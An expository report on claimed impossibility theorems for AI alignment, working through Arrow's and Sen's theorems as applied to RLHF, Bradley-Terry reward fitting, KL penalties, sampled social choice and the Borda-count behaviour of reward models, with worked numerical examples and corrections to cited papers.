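# Formal Impossibility Claims for AI Alignment: Value Aggregation, Adversarial Prompts and No-Free-Lunch Theorems

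## What an impossibility theorem about alignment states

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with what people intend, prefer or value. An impossibility theorem is a mathematical proof that nothing of a specified kind can have all of a specified set of properties. Since the late 2010s, a small literature has applied such theorems to alignment. Some papers prove, or claim to prove, that no rule for combining the preferences of people who disagree can meet every reasonable demand, that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person values, or that a system may exploit the flaws in an imperfect measure of success. Others prove, or claim to prove, that a suitable prompt can draw unwanted behaviour out of a language model, or that reaching agreement on many objectives can take more resources than anyone has. Some writers conclude that alignment itself is impossible.

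Whether that conclusion follows depends on what has to be aligned, with what, in which circumstances, and what sort of failure the proof guarantees. Short summaries of a theorem tend to leave out these details.

### Aligned with what, and when

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, treat alignment as a binary relation, so the term is incomplete until its user specifies what has to be aligned and with what. They find three ideals in the research literature that specify this differently. Some researchers want a system's measurable behaviour to match its developers' intentions. Others ask whether AI in its actual social setting meets an outside moral standard, so a recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished can still count as misaligned. A third group worries about what a far more capable future system will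 optimise for, and wants to rule out a takeover. These ideals can conflict. Reducing a chatbot's false statements is progress for someone who wants a reliable tool, but someone who fears a takeover may object that the same work makes the system more competent without adding a safeguard.

An *alignment target* is whatever a system is supposed to conform to. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use the term more narrowly, for a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function and approximately optimise in training. The wider sense suits the theorems better because several of them concern the earlier step of deciding what the target should be. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes several possible targets: an agent might do what a person instructs, what the person intends,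 what the person's behaviour shows they prefer, or what their values require. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that people click on links that do them no good, so preferences inferred from behaviour can differ from values. The target also depends on whose preferences count, the user's alone or other people's too.

A third component, on which several theorems depend, is the set of conditions under which the system has to conform. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), "full alignment" implies good behaviour that does not depend at all on predicting or controlling the inputs a system receives. This is a much stronger requirement than good behaviour on the inputs the system actually receives.

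A claim about alignment has the form "system S conforms to target T under conditions C", and changing any of the three makes it a different claim.

- If T is the shop's written instructions, no conflict need arise. If T is the combined wishes of all its customers, some of those wishes may contradict each other before anyone has trained anything.
- If C covers the questions customers really type, testing on a large sample is good evidence. If C covers every string of characters an attacker could send, the sample proves very little.
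- If S is the language model alone, a proof that the model sometimes errs settles the matter. If S also includes a filter on its replies and a clerk who approves refunds, the same proof covers only one part of S.

An impossibility theorem also needs an alignment target that is fixed in advance. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system was aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time, but if Transformers later did severe harm, a critic who judges by outcomes could relabel it misaligned. Großmann wants the target fixed in advance because, if any bad result can count as misalignment in retrospect, "alignment is impossible" becomes nearly irrefutable and stops being informative.

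### The parts of a theorem

Ann and Ben share a room with one lamp. Ann wants it on and Ben wants it off.

*Theorem.* No setting of the switch gives both Ann and Ben what they want.

*Proof.* "On" fails Ben, "off" fails Ann, and the switch has no other setting.

This proof is valid and has the same parts as the serious theorems: a class of objects (the two settings), a list of required properties (Ann gets her wish, and Ben gets his), and quantifiers ("no", "some" and "every") that set the scope of the claim. The title "No lamp can be aligned with human values" would overstate the result.

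Ann and Ben could enlarge the class of devices to include a dimmer, since both might accept a dim light, or a timetable or a second lamp with a shade. They could also weaken the list of properties and ask only that each of them gets their way half the time, which a coin toss each evening achieves on average. The theorem still holds in either case, because it covers only the original switch and the original pair of demands. It proves that this switch can't meet both demands, so one must be chosen over the other, which is useful to know if somebody has promised otherwise. It doesn't show that the switch is defective, since the switch may work perfectly for whoever presses it.

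The quantifiers also need careful reading. If no setting satisfies both Ann and Ben, then "No setting satisfies every couple in town" is true, even if all the other couples agree about their lamps. The stronger claim, "For every couple, no setting satisfies both", would then be false, but a summary can easily reduce either claim to "couples cannot agree about lamps".

Published results have the same problem. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), reports that some theorems are too specific for wide use or rest on implicit assumptions. One of its examples is Yampolskiy's own proof that humanity cannot keep safe control of a superior intelligence. The proof concerns explicit control, in which the agent takes every expressed desire literally. The survey notes that the same argument would rule out explicit control over any sufficiently complex agent, including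 a person's control over other people or themselves. Since people do manage some control over themselves and each other, the proof probably uses a notion of control that nobody needed.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

"AI cannot be aligned" may mean that the requirements contradict each other. In symbols, if $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the requirements, there is no $m$ in the class of systems or rules being studied such that $P_1(m)$ and $P_2(m)$ both hold. More data, faster computers and better engineers make no difference. The remaining options are to give up a requirement, weaken one, or look outside the class. Arrow's theorem, on rules that combine many people's rankings into one, is of this type.

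It may instead mean that no method succeeds in every case: for each method $m$ there is some case $c$ on which $m$ fails. Suppose somebody hides a coin under one of two cups. Any fixed rule for guessing fails for at least one hiding place. Yet if the coin is under the left cup nine times in ten, a player who always says "left" does very well. Different methods may fail on different cases, so the claim does not imply that some case defeats them all. A logician could fold this meaning into the previous one by adding "succeeds in every case" to the list of properties. The practical difference is that knowing which cases occur can help someone find a method that works well despite this kind of impossibility, but it cannot make contradictory properties compatible.

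An impossibility claim can also mean that some input makes a particular system fail. An example is the claim that some string of text will get a given chatbot to explain how to build a bomb. Such a claim doesn't establish how often the input turns up, how hard it is to find, or whether other chatbots have the same weakness.

The last two meanings are failures of a *worst-case guarantee*, a promise that holds for every input or environment in a class, not just typical ones. Brcic and Yampolskiy hold that safety calls for such guarantees, and they model the search for them as a game against an ideal adversary. They also conclude that 100% guarantees are unattainable but probabilistic ones are attainable, and they leave open how much probability is enough. Großmann's thesis is more qualified than his title. He grants that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions,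 but denies that alignment can be guaranteed in general across open-ended deployment. He does not settle for "almost always" because rare failures add up at scale. To use illustrative figures, a system that fails once in a million conversations and holds fifty million a day fails fifty times a day. That is tolerable if each failure is a wrongly approved refund, but it may not be if the failures include help with a nerve agent. The average failure rate is even less reassuring when an adversary can choose the inputs. A worst-case theorem therefore matters to the extent that single failures are grave or that somebody is looking for them, and both have to be established separately from the theorem.

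### Where impossibility comes from

The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy lists more than forty results and sorts them by the mechanism that produces the impossibility. They attribute almost all of these results to a mismatch of size, such as the one between a finite record and an infinite range of explanations.

| Mechanism | What stands in the way | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A formal system cannot settle every question that one can state in it | Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
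| Indistinguishability | Different hidden causes produce the same data | Splitting observed behaviour into preferences and planning |
| Induction | A finite amount of experience fits many hypotheses | No-free-lunch theorems |
| Tradeoffs | Several criteria conflict, and no option is best on all of them | Arrow's theorem |
| Intractability | An answer exists, but computing it takes too many resources | Building up ethics from individual cases |

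Indistinguishability and induction look alike but call for different remedies. Indistinguishability can be resolved only with a different kind of information. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten can't learn what the numbers are by hearing the sum again. With induction, more experience does narrow the possibilities, and the difficulty is deciding what to believe in the meantime. A no-free-lunch theorem makes this difficulty precise. If every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average, so none is better than guessing. The result no longer holds once the problems have some structure, as real-world problems usually do.

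This report does not cover undecidability proofs, which show that no program can answer certain questions about all programs. They are a separate family that belongs under deduction.

The classification is useful for asking what would remove an impossibility, but not every entry is a proven theorem. The paper's own table lists several as unproven, including Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. The paper also describes the level of its definitions as "lawyerese". It defines alignment as a property of a group of systems, each of which gains at least as much from working together as it would if some of them acted selfishly. This is a respectable idea from game theory, but a chatbot could follow its instructions exactly without satisfying it.

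### How human feedback trains a model

Many of the theorems concern one method of training. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an agent's action in each situation. A *reward function* scores outcomes or actions, and training searches for a policy with a high expected score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as its first example. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One policy is to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F.

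A language model is a probability distribution over text. It builds a text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

If the tokens of a three-token text have probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, each given the tokens before it, the text has probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. Given a prompt, the model gives a probability distribution over replies, so it is a policy in which the prompt is the situation and the reply is the action.

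Nobody can write down a reward function for "a good reply", so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human comparisons instead. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They show people pairs of replies to the same prompt, record which reply each person prefers, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. Then they train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a *proxy reward* because it stands in for the true reward, which is unknown or hard to measure.

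To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*. Every reply has a hidden score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result because only the difference matters. Fitting reverses the calculation, so if A wins 73 comparisons in 100, the fitted scores end up about 1 apart. This assumes that any split in people's choices is noise around a single score for each reply. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

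Training hard against a proxy is risky, so developers add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. They measure the distance by *KL divergence*, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of comparison. With natural logarithms, the divergence of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from a fair coin is about 0.37, while that of the fair coin from the biased one is about 0.51. Training then maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the language model's divergence from the starting model, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer together.

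KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when a rare worst case has become much more likely. Suppose training raises the probability of one dangerous reply from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 and leaves the other replies in the same proportions to one another. The dangerous reply is now 100 times as likely, but the divergence is less than 0.004.

Lambert also describes RLHF as now only one part of a longer training process, which includes imitation of chosen examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. He writes that by 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training. A theorem about reward models fitted to human comparisons therefore covers one stage of a current system's training, though it is the stage where people's preferences enter most directly.

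## Arrow's and Sen's theorems applied to human feedback

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each reply one score, regardless of who is judging. If judges disagree because they want different things, someone has to decide how to combine their judgments into that score. An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes many people's preferences and returns one collective ranking, choice or policy. Social choice theory, the study of such rules, took its modern form in the 1950s, and the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen proved two of its best-known impossibility theorems. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies both theorems to RLHF and concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

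### Majorities that go in a circle

Mishra imagines a group of judges who rank three outputs of a language model.

| Share of judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
| 45% | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 1 |
| 25% | Output 3 | Output 1 | Output 2 |

Suppose the judges vote on each pair. Output 1 beats output 2 by 55 to 45, because the judges who like output 3 best also prefer 1 to 2. Output 2 beats output 3 by 75 to 25, and output 3 beats output 1 by 70 to 30. Each judge has a consistent ranking, yet majorities prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*. Whichever output the model learns to produce, a majority of the judges would prefer another.

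Mishra uses the table to make a weaker point, that different voting rules can pick different winners. He says that plurality voting, which counts only first choices, selects output 1, while majority voting on the full rankings selects output 2. He seems to have swapped the winners. Output 2 wins under plurality because it has the most first choices. Output 1 wins a runoff. Output 3 has the fewest first choices and drops out, its 25% go to output 1, and output 1 then beats output 2 by 55 to 45. The two rules still pick different winners, so his point holds. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules produce three different winners.

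### Arrow's theorem

Arrow looked for a rule that turns people's rankings into one collective ranking. He wanted it to meet these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Pareto*: if everybody strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.
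- *Transitivity*: if the collective ranking puts x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it puts x at least as high as z.
- *No dictator*: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

No rule meets all five of Arrow's conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people. Mishra's list of conditions omits unrestricted domain, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* includes.

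Independence is stricter than it looks, and plurality voting violates it. In Mishra's table, plurality puts output 2 above output 1, with 45% of first choices to 30%. If the 25% who rank output 3 first move it to last place, output 1 rises to 55% of first choices and overtakes output 2, even though nobody has changed how they rank outputs 1 and 2 against each other.

A group of people is *decisive* for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y, regardless of what anyone else prefers. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is decisive for every pair. The proof shrinks this group, keeping it decisive, until it contains one person.

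Suppose the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in a group G prefers x to y and everyone outside G prefers y to x. Now suppose that, with a third alternative z, the members of G rank x above y above z, and the outsiders rank y above both x and z. The collective ranking then puts x above y, by assumption, and y above z, because everyone prefers y to z. By transitivity, it puts x above z. This holds however the outsiders rank x against z, and by independence the collective order of x and z depends only on how individuals rank those two, so G is decisive for x over z. Similar steps show that G is decisive for every other pair.

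Next, take a decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts, A and B. Let A rank the outputs 1-2-3, like the 30% in Mishra's table, let B rank them 2-3-1, like his 45%, and let everybody else rank them 3-1-2, like his 25%. A and B both prefer 2 to 3, and together they are decisive, so 2 ends up above 3. That leaves the position of output 1:

- If 1 ends up above 3, A has got its way against everybody else, because only A prefers 1 to 3.
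- If 1 does not end up above 3, then 2 is above 3 and 3 is at least level with 1, so 2 is above 1. B has then got its way against everybody else, because only B prefers 2 to 1.

Either way, a smaller group has won on one pair against all opposition, so by the previous step it is decisive for every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

The proof therefore relies on the Condorcet cycle. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* attributes the impossibility to the independence condition. A rule that handles one pair at a time cannot use the fact that each voter's preferences are transitive. It treats the votes as if they might have come from voters with cyclic preferences.

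### Sen's theorem

Sen's theorem is about individual rights. In his example, which Mishra quotes, a person who wants pink walls should have them, even if most of the neighbours prefer white. A person has a *protected pair* of alternatives if the two differ only in something private to that person. If the person prefers x to y in that pair, the rule must not choose y. *Minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each have a protected pair. Sen proved that no rule that chooses something for every combination of rankings satisfies both minimal liberalism and Pareto.

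A small example shows the difficulty. Ann and Ben each have a chatbot, and either Ann's tells crude jokes, Ben's does, or neither does. Ann dislikes crude jokes but thinks they harm Ben more than her, so she ranks "neither" first, "Ann's" second and "Ben's" third. Ben likes the jokes but would rather Ann had to hear them, so he ranks "Ann's" first, "Ben's" second and "neither" third.

1. "Neither" and "Ann's" differ only in what Ann's chatbot does. Ann prefers "neither", which rules out "Ann's".
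2. "Neither" and "Ben's" differ only in what Ben's chatbot does. Ben prefers "Ben's", which rules out "neither".
3. Both prefer "Ann's" to "Ben's", so Pareto rules out "Ben's".

No alternative is left to choose. If the two protected pairs have no alternative in common, the same argument takes four steps and uses the Pareto condition twice. If the pairs are identical, two people with opposite preferences contradict each other immediately. Sen's original example was similar. According to Mishra, it concerned a prude, a lewd person and who may read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

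Sen's theorem does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives or transitivity, so Mishra calls it stronger than Arrow's, though it also adds a condition, minimal liberalism, that Arrow's theorem does not use.

Mishra's own illustration does not produce a contradiction. In it, a model can describe a political party as fascist (output 1), as not fascist (output 2) or as too complicated for either label (output 3). Judge A ranks these 3-1-2 and judge B ranks them 2-3-1. Mishra lets B decide both between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3, which just reproduces B's ranking. Mishra writes that taking the outputs from one judge breaks the Pareto condition, but that condition excludes an output only if *everybody* prefers some other one, and B likes output 2 best. To get the contradiction, A must decide between 1 and 2, and B between 2 and 3. Then A's preference excludes 2, B's excludes 3, and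 the Pareto condition excludes 1 because both judges prefer 3 to it.

The repair fixes the logic but makes the example harder to believe. A wall belongs to somebody, but it is much less clear why A should have a private right to decide whether a model that everybody uses calls a party fascist. Mishra's other suggestion, a user who doesn't want to encounter certain stereotypes, is closer to a private matter, at least when the stereotypes would appear in that user's own conversations.

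### From the theorems to "impossible"

Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating every judge equally. But the theorem does not rule out equal treatment. Social choice theorists call a rule *anonymous* if the result stays the same when two voters swap ballots. All three rules in the 23-voter example are anonymous, as Conitzer and colleagues note, but they violate independence.

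Mishra draws a stronger conclusion from Sen's theorem, that any agent built with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". Sen proved that for *some* combination of preferences, a rule must violate either the Pareto principle or someone's right to decide between a protected pair of options. He did not prove that this happens for the preferences people actually have, let alone that everyone loses out. A model trained on one judge's ranking would be undemocratic, but it would match that judge's preferences.

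Mishra's practical advice is more convincing. He proposes that developers publish the rule they use to combine feedback, which companies such as OpenAI did not report in 2023. Two developers could combine the same feedback by different rules and end up with different models, and an auditor who didn't know the rules could not tell why. He also proposes aligning models narrowly with particular groups of users.

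Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against naively reading Arrow's theorem as showing that democracy by direct public input is untenable. They argue that the conditions worth having depend on the decision at hand, and that RLHF is not much like an election. In an election, voters can rank every candidate on a short, fixed list, and the result is a winner. In RLHF, the alternatives are all possible prompts paired with all possible replies, each judge compares only a handful, and the result is a function that has to score replies nobody has seen.

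They therefore reformulate some of the standard conditions. They represent a prompt and its reply as a list of features $a$. Person $i$ gives those features the weights $\theta_i$, and the person's reward is the weighted sum $\langle\theta_i,a\rangle$. Unanimity then requires the collective score of $a$ to exceed that of $a'$ by more than a margin $\varepsilon$ whenever every person's reward does so. The plain average of everyone's rewards meets this condition, gives a transitive ranking, has no dictator, and compares two replies without regard to any third.

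This does not refute Arrow. It works because an average uses how much people care, and Arrow's rules see only rankings.

### Ways out and what they cost

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) is mainly about theorems other than Arrow's, but Eckersley also remarks that Arrow's may not apply to AI systems. He attributes Arrow's result to the constraints that one person's preferences are not comparable with another's and that the rule must give people an incentive to answer honestly. He is right about comparability, but honesty is not one of Arrow's conditions. It comes from a related theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, which shows that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a false ballot.

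*Cardinal* preferences, which record how much better one option is than another, do not by themselves avoid Arrow's theorem. Suppose Ann scores x at 9 and y at 2. If her scale has no fixed zero or unit, stretching and shifting it can turn these scores into 6 and 5, or any other two numbers in the same order. A rule that respects independence and ignores such rescaling can therefore use only the order, so Arrow's theorem still applies. Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, includes this indifference to rescaling among the conditions of an Arrow-like theorem about learning from three or more sources of data, and names the lack of comparability between sources as one of the main obstacles.

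The escape therefore requires a common unit, so that a gap of 3 on Ann's scale counts for as much as a gap of 3 on Ben's. Ordinary RLHF does not supply one, because its raw data are choices between two replies. A Bradley–Terry score fitted to those choices reflects how often people chose a reply, which need not match how much they cared. Conitzer and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the ratings of different kinds of people, then combining the predictions by an explicit formula, but someone must still decide how one person's ratings compare with another's.

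Evaluators can also gain by exaggerating their ratings. In an example from the same paper, two evaluators rate a reply 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3, so the average is 5. By reporting 0, the third pulls the average down to 4, closer to the rating they wanted. The median would stay at 6, but it doesn't reflect how strongly the dissenter feels. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic answers a less pressing problem when there are so many alternatives and the outcome is a scoring function.

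Unrestricted domain is the condition most open to doubt in practice, because a developer needs a rule that works for one actual group of judges, not for every conceivable group. Suppose replies differ only in how cautious they are, and each judge has a favourite level of caution and likes a reply less the further it lies from that level in either direction. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black showed that pairwise majority voting among an odd number of people with single-peaked preferences always gives a proper ranking. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the preferences in a Condorcet cycle are therefore not single-peaked. This is true of Mishra's table. With three options on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences puts the middle one last, but in his table each output comes last for somebody, so none can be the middle one.

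If the judges disagree about caution, length and politics at once, their preferences may not fit on a single line, and cycles can return. The theorem does not establish how often cycles occur in real feedback, which is an empirical question.

A developer gains very little by dropping the demand for a full ranking, even though a chatbot needs only one good reply. A reward model produces a full ranking anyway, because its scores are numbers, and Conitzer and colleagues cite a similar theorem for rules that return only a winner or a set of acceptable options. For rankings, they conclude that in general a rule without dictators, oligarchies or vetoes has to weaken independence.

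One weaker substitute is *independence of clones*. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options and its supporters split 26–26, the Indian restaurant wins a plurality vote with 48%. A good rule should not let a near-duplicate change the result in this way. Conitzer and colleagues think this matters more for chatbots than for restaurants, since two replies are often almost the same. They add that the Borda count, a points system implicit in some standard forms of RLHF, badly violates independence of clones. Even a rule that satisfies it lets people's views about a third reply affect how two others are ranked, so the outcome can depend on which replies the developers included.

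Another option is a lottery, which suits language models because they already generate text partly at random. The simplest lottery picks a judge at random and follows that person's ranking. With Mishra's judges, it gives outputs 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%. It respects unanimity and independence, and every judge has the same chance of deciding. But each draw makes one judge a dictator, and a quarter of draws produce output 3, although three quarters of the judges prefer output 2 to output 3.

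A less crude lottery gives the outputs probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. In a vote against any fixed output, it wins as many votes as it loses on average, so no single output beats it. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that randomness may be justified on controversial questions, where always giving the same answer would leave out relevant considerations. They also suggest letting the model list several typical answers in one reply. Neither idea suits dangerous requests. If one judge in a hundred wants the model to help with poisonings, letting a randomly chosen judge decide would make it help one time in a hundred.

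Finally, developers can stop looking for one output that suits everyone. Dai and Fleisig separate preferences that a model can adapt to each user from judgments that have to affect all users. How best to explain a maths problem seems to be a preference, while how to discuss a conspiracy theory seems to be a judgment. Conitzer and colleagues compare using separate models to a dinner party splitting up to go to different restaurants. They warn that separate models can divide people unnecessarily, that a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that AI systems with different goals may come into conflict.

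Giving each person a separate model doesn't get around Sen's theorem either. Ann and Ben already had their own chatbots, and the conflict arose because each had preferences about the other's. If each cared only about their own, both could have what they wanted.

### Sampled judges and sampled questions

A developer never sees everyone's preferences on every issue. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, asks whether Arrow's theorem still holds in this situation. In the model, there are many *issues*, each with $N$ possible outcomes. The developer draws a sample $S$ of pairs, each consisting of a random issue and a random person's ranking of its outcomes. A mechanism uses the sample to produce a collective profile, which is one ranking for every issue. The profile must come from a permitted set $\mathcal{C}$, because a language model may be unable to produce every combination of rankings.

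In Qiu's conditions, "with high probability" means with a probability of at least $1-e^{-\alpha|S|}$ for some positive constant $\alpha$, so that the exceptions die out quickly as the sample grows. (His paper prints the exponent without the minus sign, which would make the bound negative.)

- *Probabilistic Pareto efficiency*: let $C$ and $C'$ be permitted profiles that are identical except that, on one issue, $C$ has outcome $c$ above $c'$ and $C'$ has the two swapped. If the whole population prefers $c$ to $c'$, then with high probability the mechanism does not return $C'$.
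- *Weak probabilistic independence*: if two populations differ only in their preferences on one issue, and the same share of each prefers $c$ to $c'$ there, then with high probability the mechanism puts $c$ and $c'$ in the same order for both.
- *Weak probabilistic convergence*: unless the population splits exactly evenly between $c$ and $c'$, there is one order of the two that the mechanism returns with high probability.

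Qiu also has a non-dictatorship condition, under which no group smaller than half the population can force the result in both directions on any pair of outcomes. Every mechanism of this kind satisfies it because people are not identified in the sample and are therefore interchangeable.

If $N$ is at least 3 and every combination of rankings is permitted, no mechanism satisfies all three listed conditions. The proof reduces the problem to Arrow's theorem. It divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks, with everyone in a block sharing the same ranking, so that no pair can tie. By convergence, the mechanism settles on one result as the sample grows. From then on it behaves like an ordinary voting rule, so Arrow's theorem applies despite the sampling.

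Restricting what the mechanism may return can avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Qiu imagines a jury that must recommend penalties for two burglars, one who stole $5,000 and one who stole $50,000, and that won't punish the smaller theft more harshly. This links the two recommendations, so the jury cannot reorder the penalties for one burglar without regard to the other. Qiu calls the order "$c$ above $c'$" *privileged* if every permitted profile with $c'$ above $c$ remains permitted after the two swap places. He draws an arrow from $c$ to $c'$ for each privileged order and looks for a loop through three or more outcomes. Since privilege carries along a chain of arrows, any two outcomes on a loop can swap places freely.

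If any issue has such a loop, a stronger version of the impossibility holds. Pareto efficiency is unchanged. Independence and convergence now apply only to pairs that are privileged in both directions, but independence must also hold between populations that differ on other issues. Without loops, Qiu can construct some permitted sets for which a suitable mechanism exists, but whether one exists for all of them is an open question. He suggests that the ingrained habits of language models may restrict them in a similar way, though he admits that these habits are often only probable tendencies, less clear-cut than in human cases like the jury's. This would be an odd solution, because the mechanism would work only if the model could not learn some of the rankings people might want.

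Qiu's result for yes-or-no issues, which Qiu takes to include RLHF's pairwise comparisons, is more encouraging. A mechanism can return the permitted profile that agrees with the most sampled votes. With a large enough sample, this profile comes close to the best permitted profile for the whole population. A more flexible permitted set requires a larger sample.

If we treat "1 or 2", "2 or 3" and "3 or 1" as equally important issues for Mishra's judges, and allow only answers that form a ranking, the best ranking is 2-3-1, which agrees with 63% of the votes on average. It overrules the narrowest majority, the 55% who prefer output 1 to output 2. That majority would win if output 3 did not exist, so this method violates Arrow's independence condition after all.

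### Who chooses the rule

Since no rule has every property Arrow wanted, choosing a rule means giving up some property, and the theorem does not determine which. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make a broader objection of this kind. They argue that developers who let the public decide because they cannot agree on a moral theory must still decide who has a say, how to measure what people think, and how to combine the answers. On this view, aggregation moves the moral choices into these decisions and often hides them there. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that designers must make such decisions up front and cannot leave them to the AI.

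Baum and Slavkovik present this as a disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues, but the two groups differ less than that suggests. Conitzer and colleagues also ask whose feedback should count, what form it should take, and whether the norms of democratic voting carry over to AI. They are more optimistic that social choice theory can help answer these questions.

Baum and Slavkovik add that a system may have to combine other considerations as well as people's votes. Their example is a moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and is also an important historical document in the public domain. On these points, leaving the picture up gets two favourable marks and one unfavourable one, and removing it gets one of each. If the system counts favourable marks, the picture stays. If any unfavourable mark works as a veto, neither option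 is permissible. The result depends on how the system combines the considerations, even though no one has voted.

A human judge comparing two replies about the photograph must also weigh the child's dignity against the historical record before choosing one. The reward model then learns from that choice, which does not show how the judge weighed the two.

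## How reward models combine the judgements of people who disagree

A developer who fits one reward model to many people's comparisons has chosen an aggregation rule, whether or not anybody discussed it. The model's input doesn't identify the judge, so fitting has to turn conflicting choices into a single number for each reply. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The judge's identity is one example. Another is the judge's instructions, since a company may ask some judges to pick the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one.

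### What the fitted scores measure

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks replies by *Borda count*. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, and adds up the points over all voters. For comparison data, the Borda count of reply $a$ is its average rate of winning:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c}p(a,c).$$

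Here $m$ is the number of replies, $p(a,c)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers $a$ to $c$, and $p(a,a)$ counts as one half.

The proof is short. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding the scores that make the observed choices as likely as possible. At the best fit, a small change in any one score makes no difference to that likelihood, which gives an equation for each reply $a$:

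$$\sum_{c}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c}p(a,c),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for $a$ if it is compared with every reply once, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The function $F(t)=\sum_c\sigma(t-r_c)$ is the same for every reply and increases with $t$. Since $F(r_a)=m\cdot BC(a)$, a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. If the developer adds the usual penalty on large scores, $F$ gains a term that also increases with $t$, so the argument still holds.

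The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each reply any score at all.

Suppose three judges rank three replies A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A.

| | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins, although A beats each of the other replies, including B, by three votes to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head.

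With C's Bradley–Terry score set at 0, the best fit puts A at about 1.24 and B at about 1.55. B scores higher because all five judges prefer it to C. The fitted model predicts that 42% of judges prefer A to B and 78% prefer A to C, when the true share is 60% in both cases. It gets A's total number of wins right but not the individual predictions, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three pairwise shares.

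If the developer leaves C out, A wins by three points to two. So whether a chatbot learns to prefer A to B can depend on whether the developer included a third reply that hardly anyone wants, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

Choosing B isn't obviously a mistake. Suppose we could measure how much each judge values each reply on a common scale from 0 to 1. If the three value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the two value B at 1 and A at 0, then B's average is 0.94 and A's is 0.6. But the rankings would be the same if the three valued B at only 0.1 and the two valued it at only 0.2, and B's average would then be 0.14 while A's stayed at 0.6.

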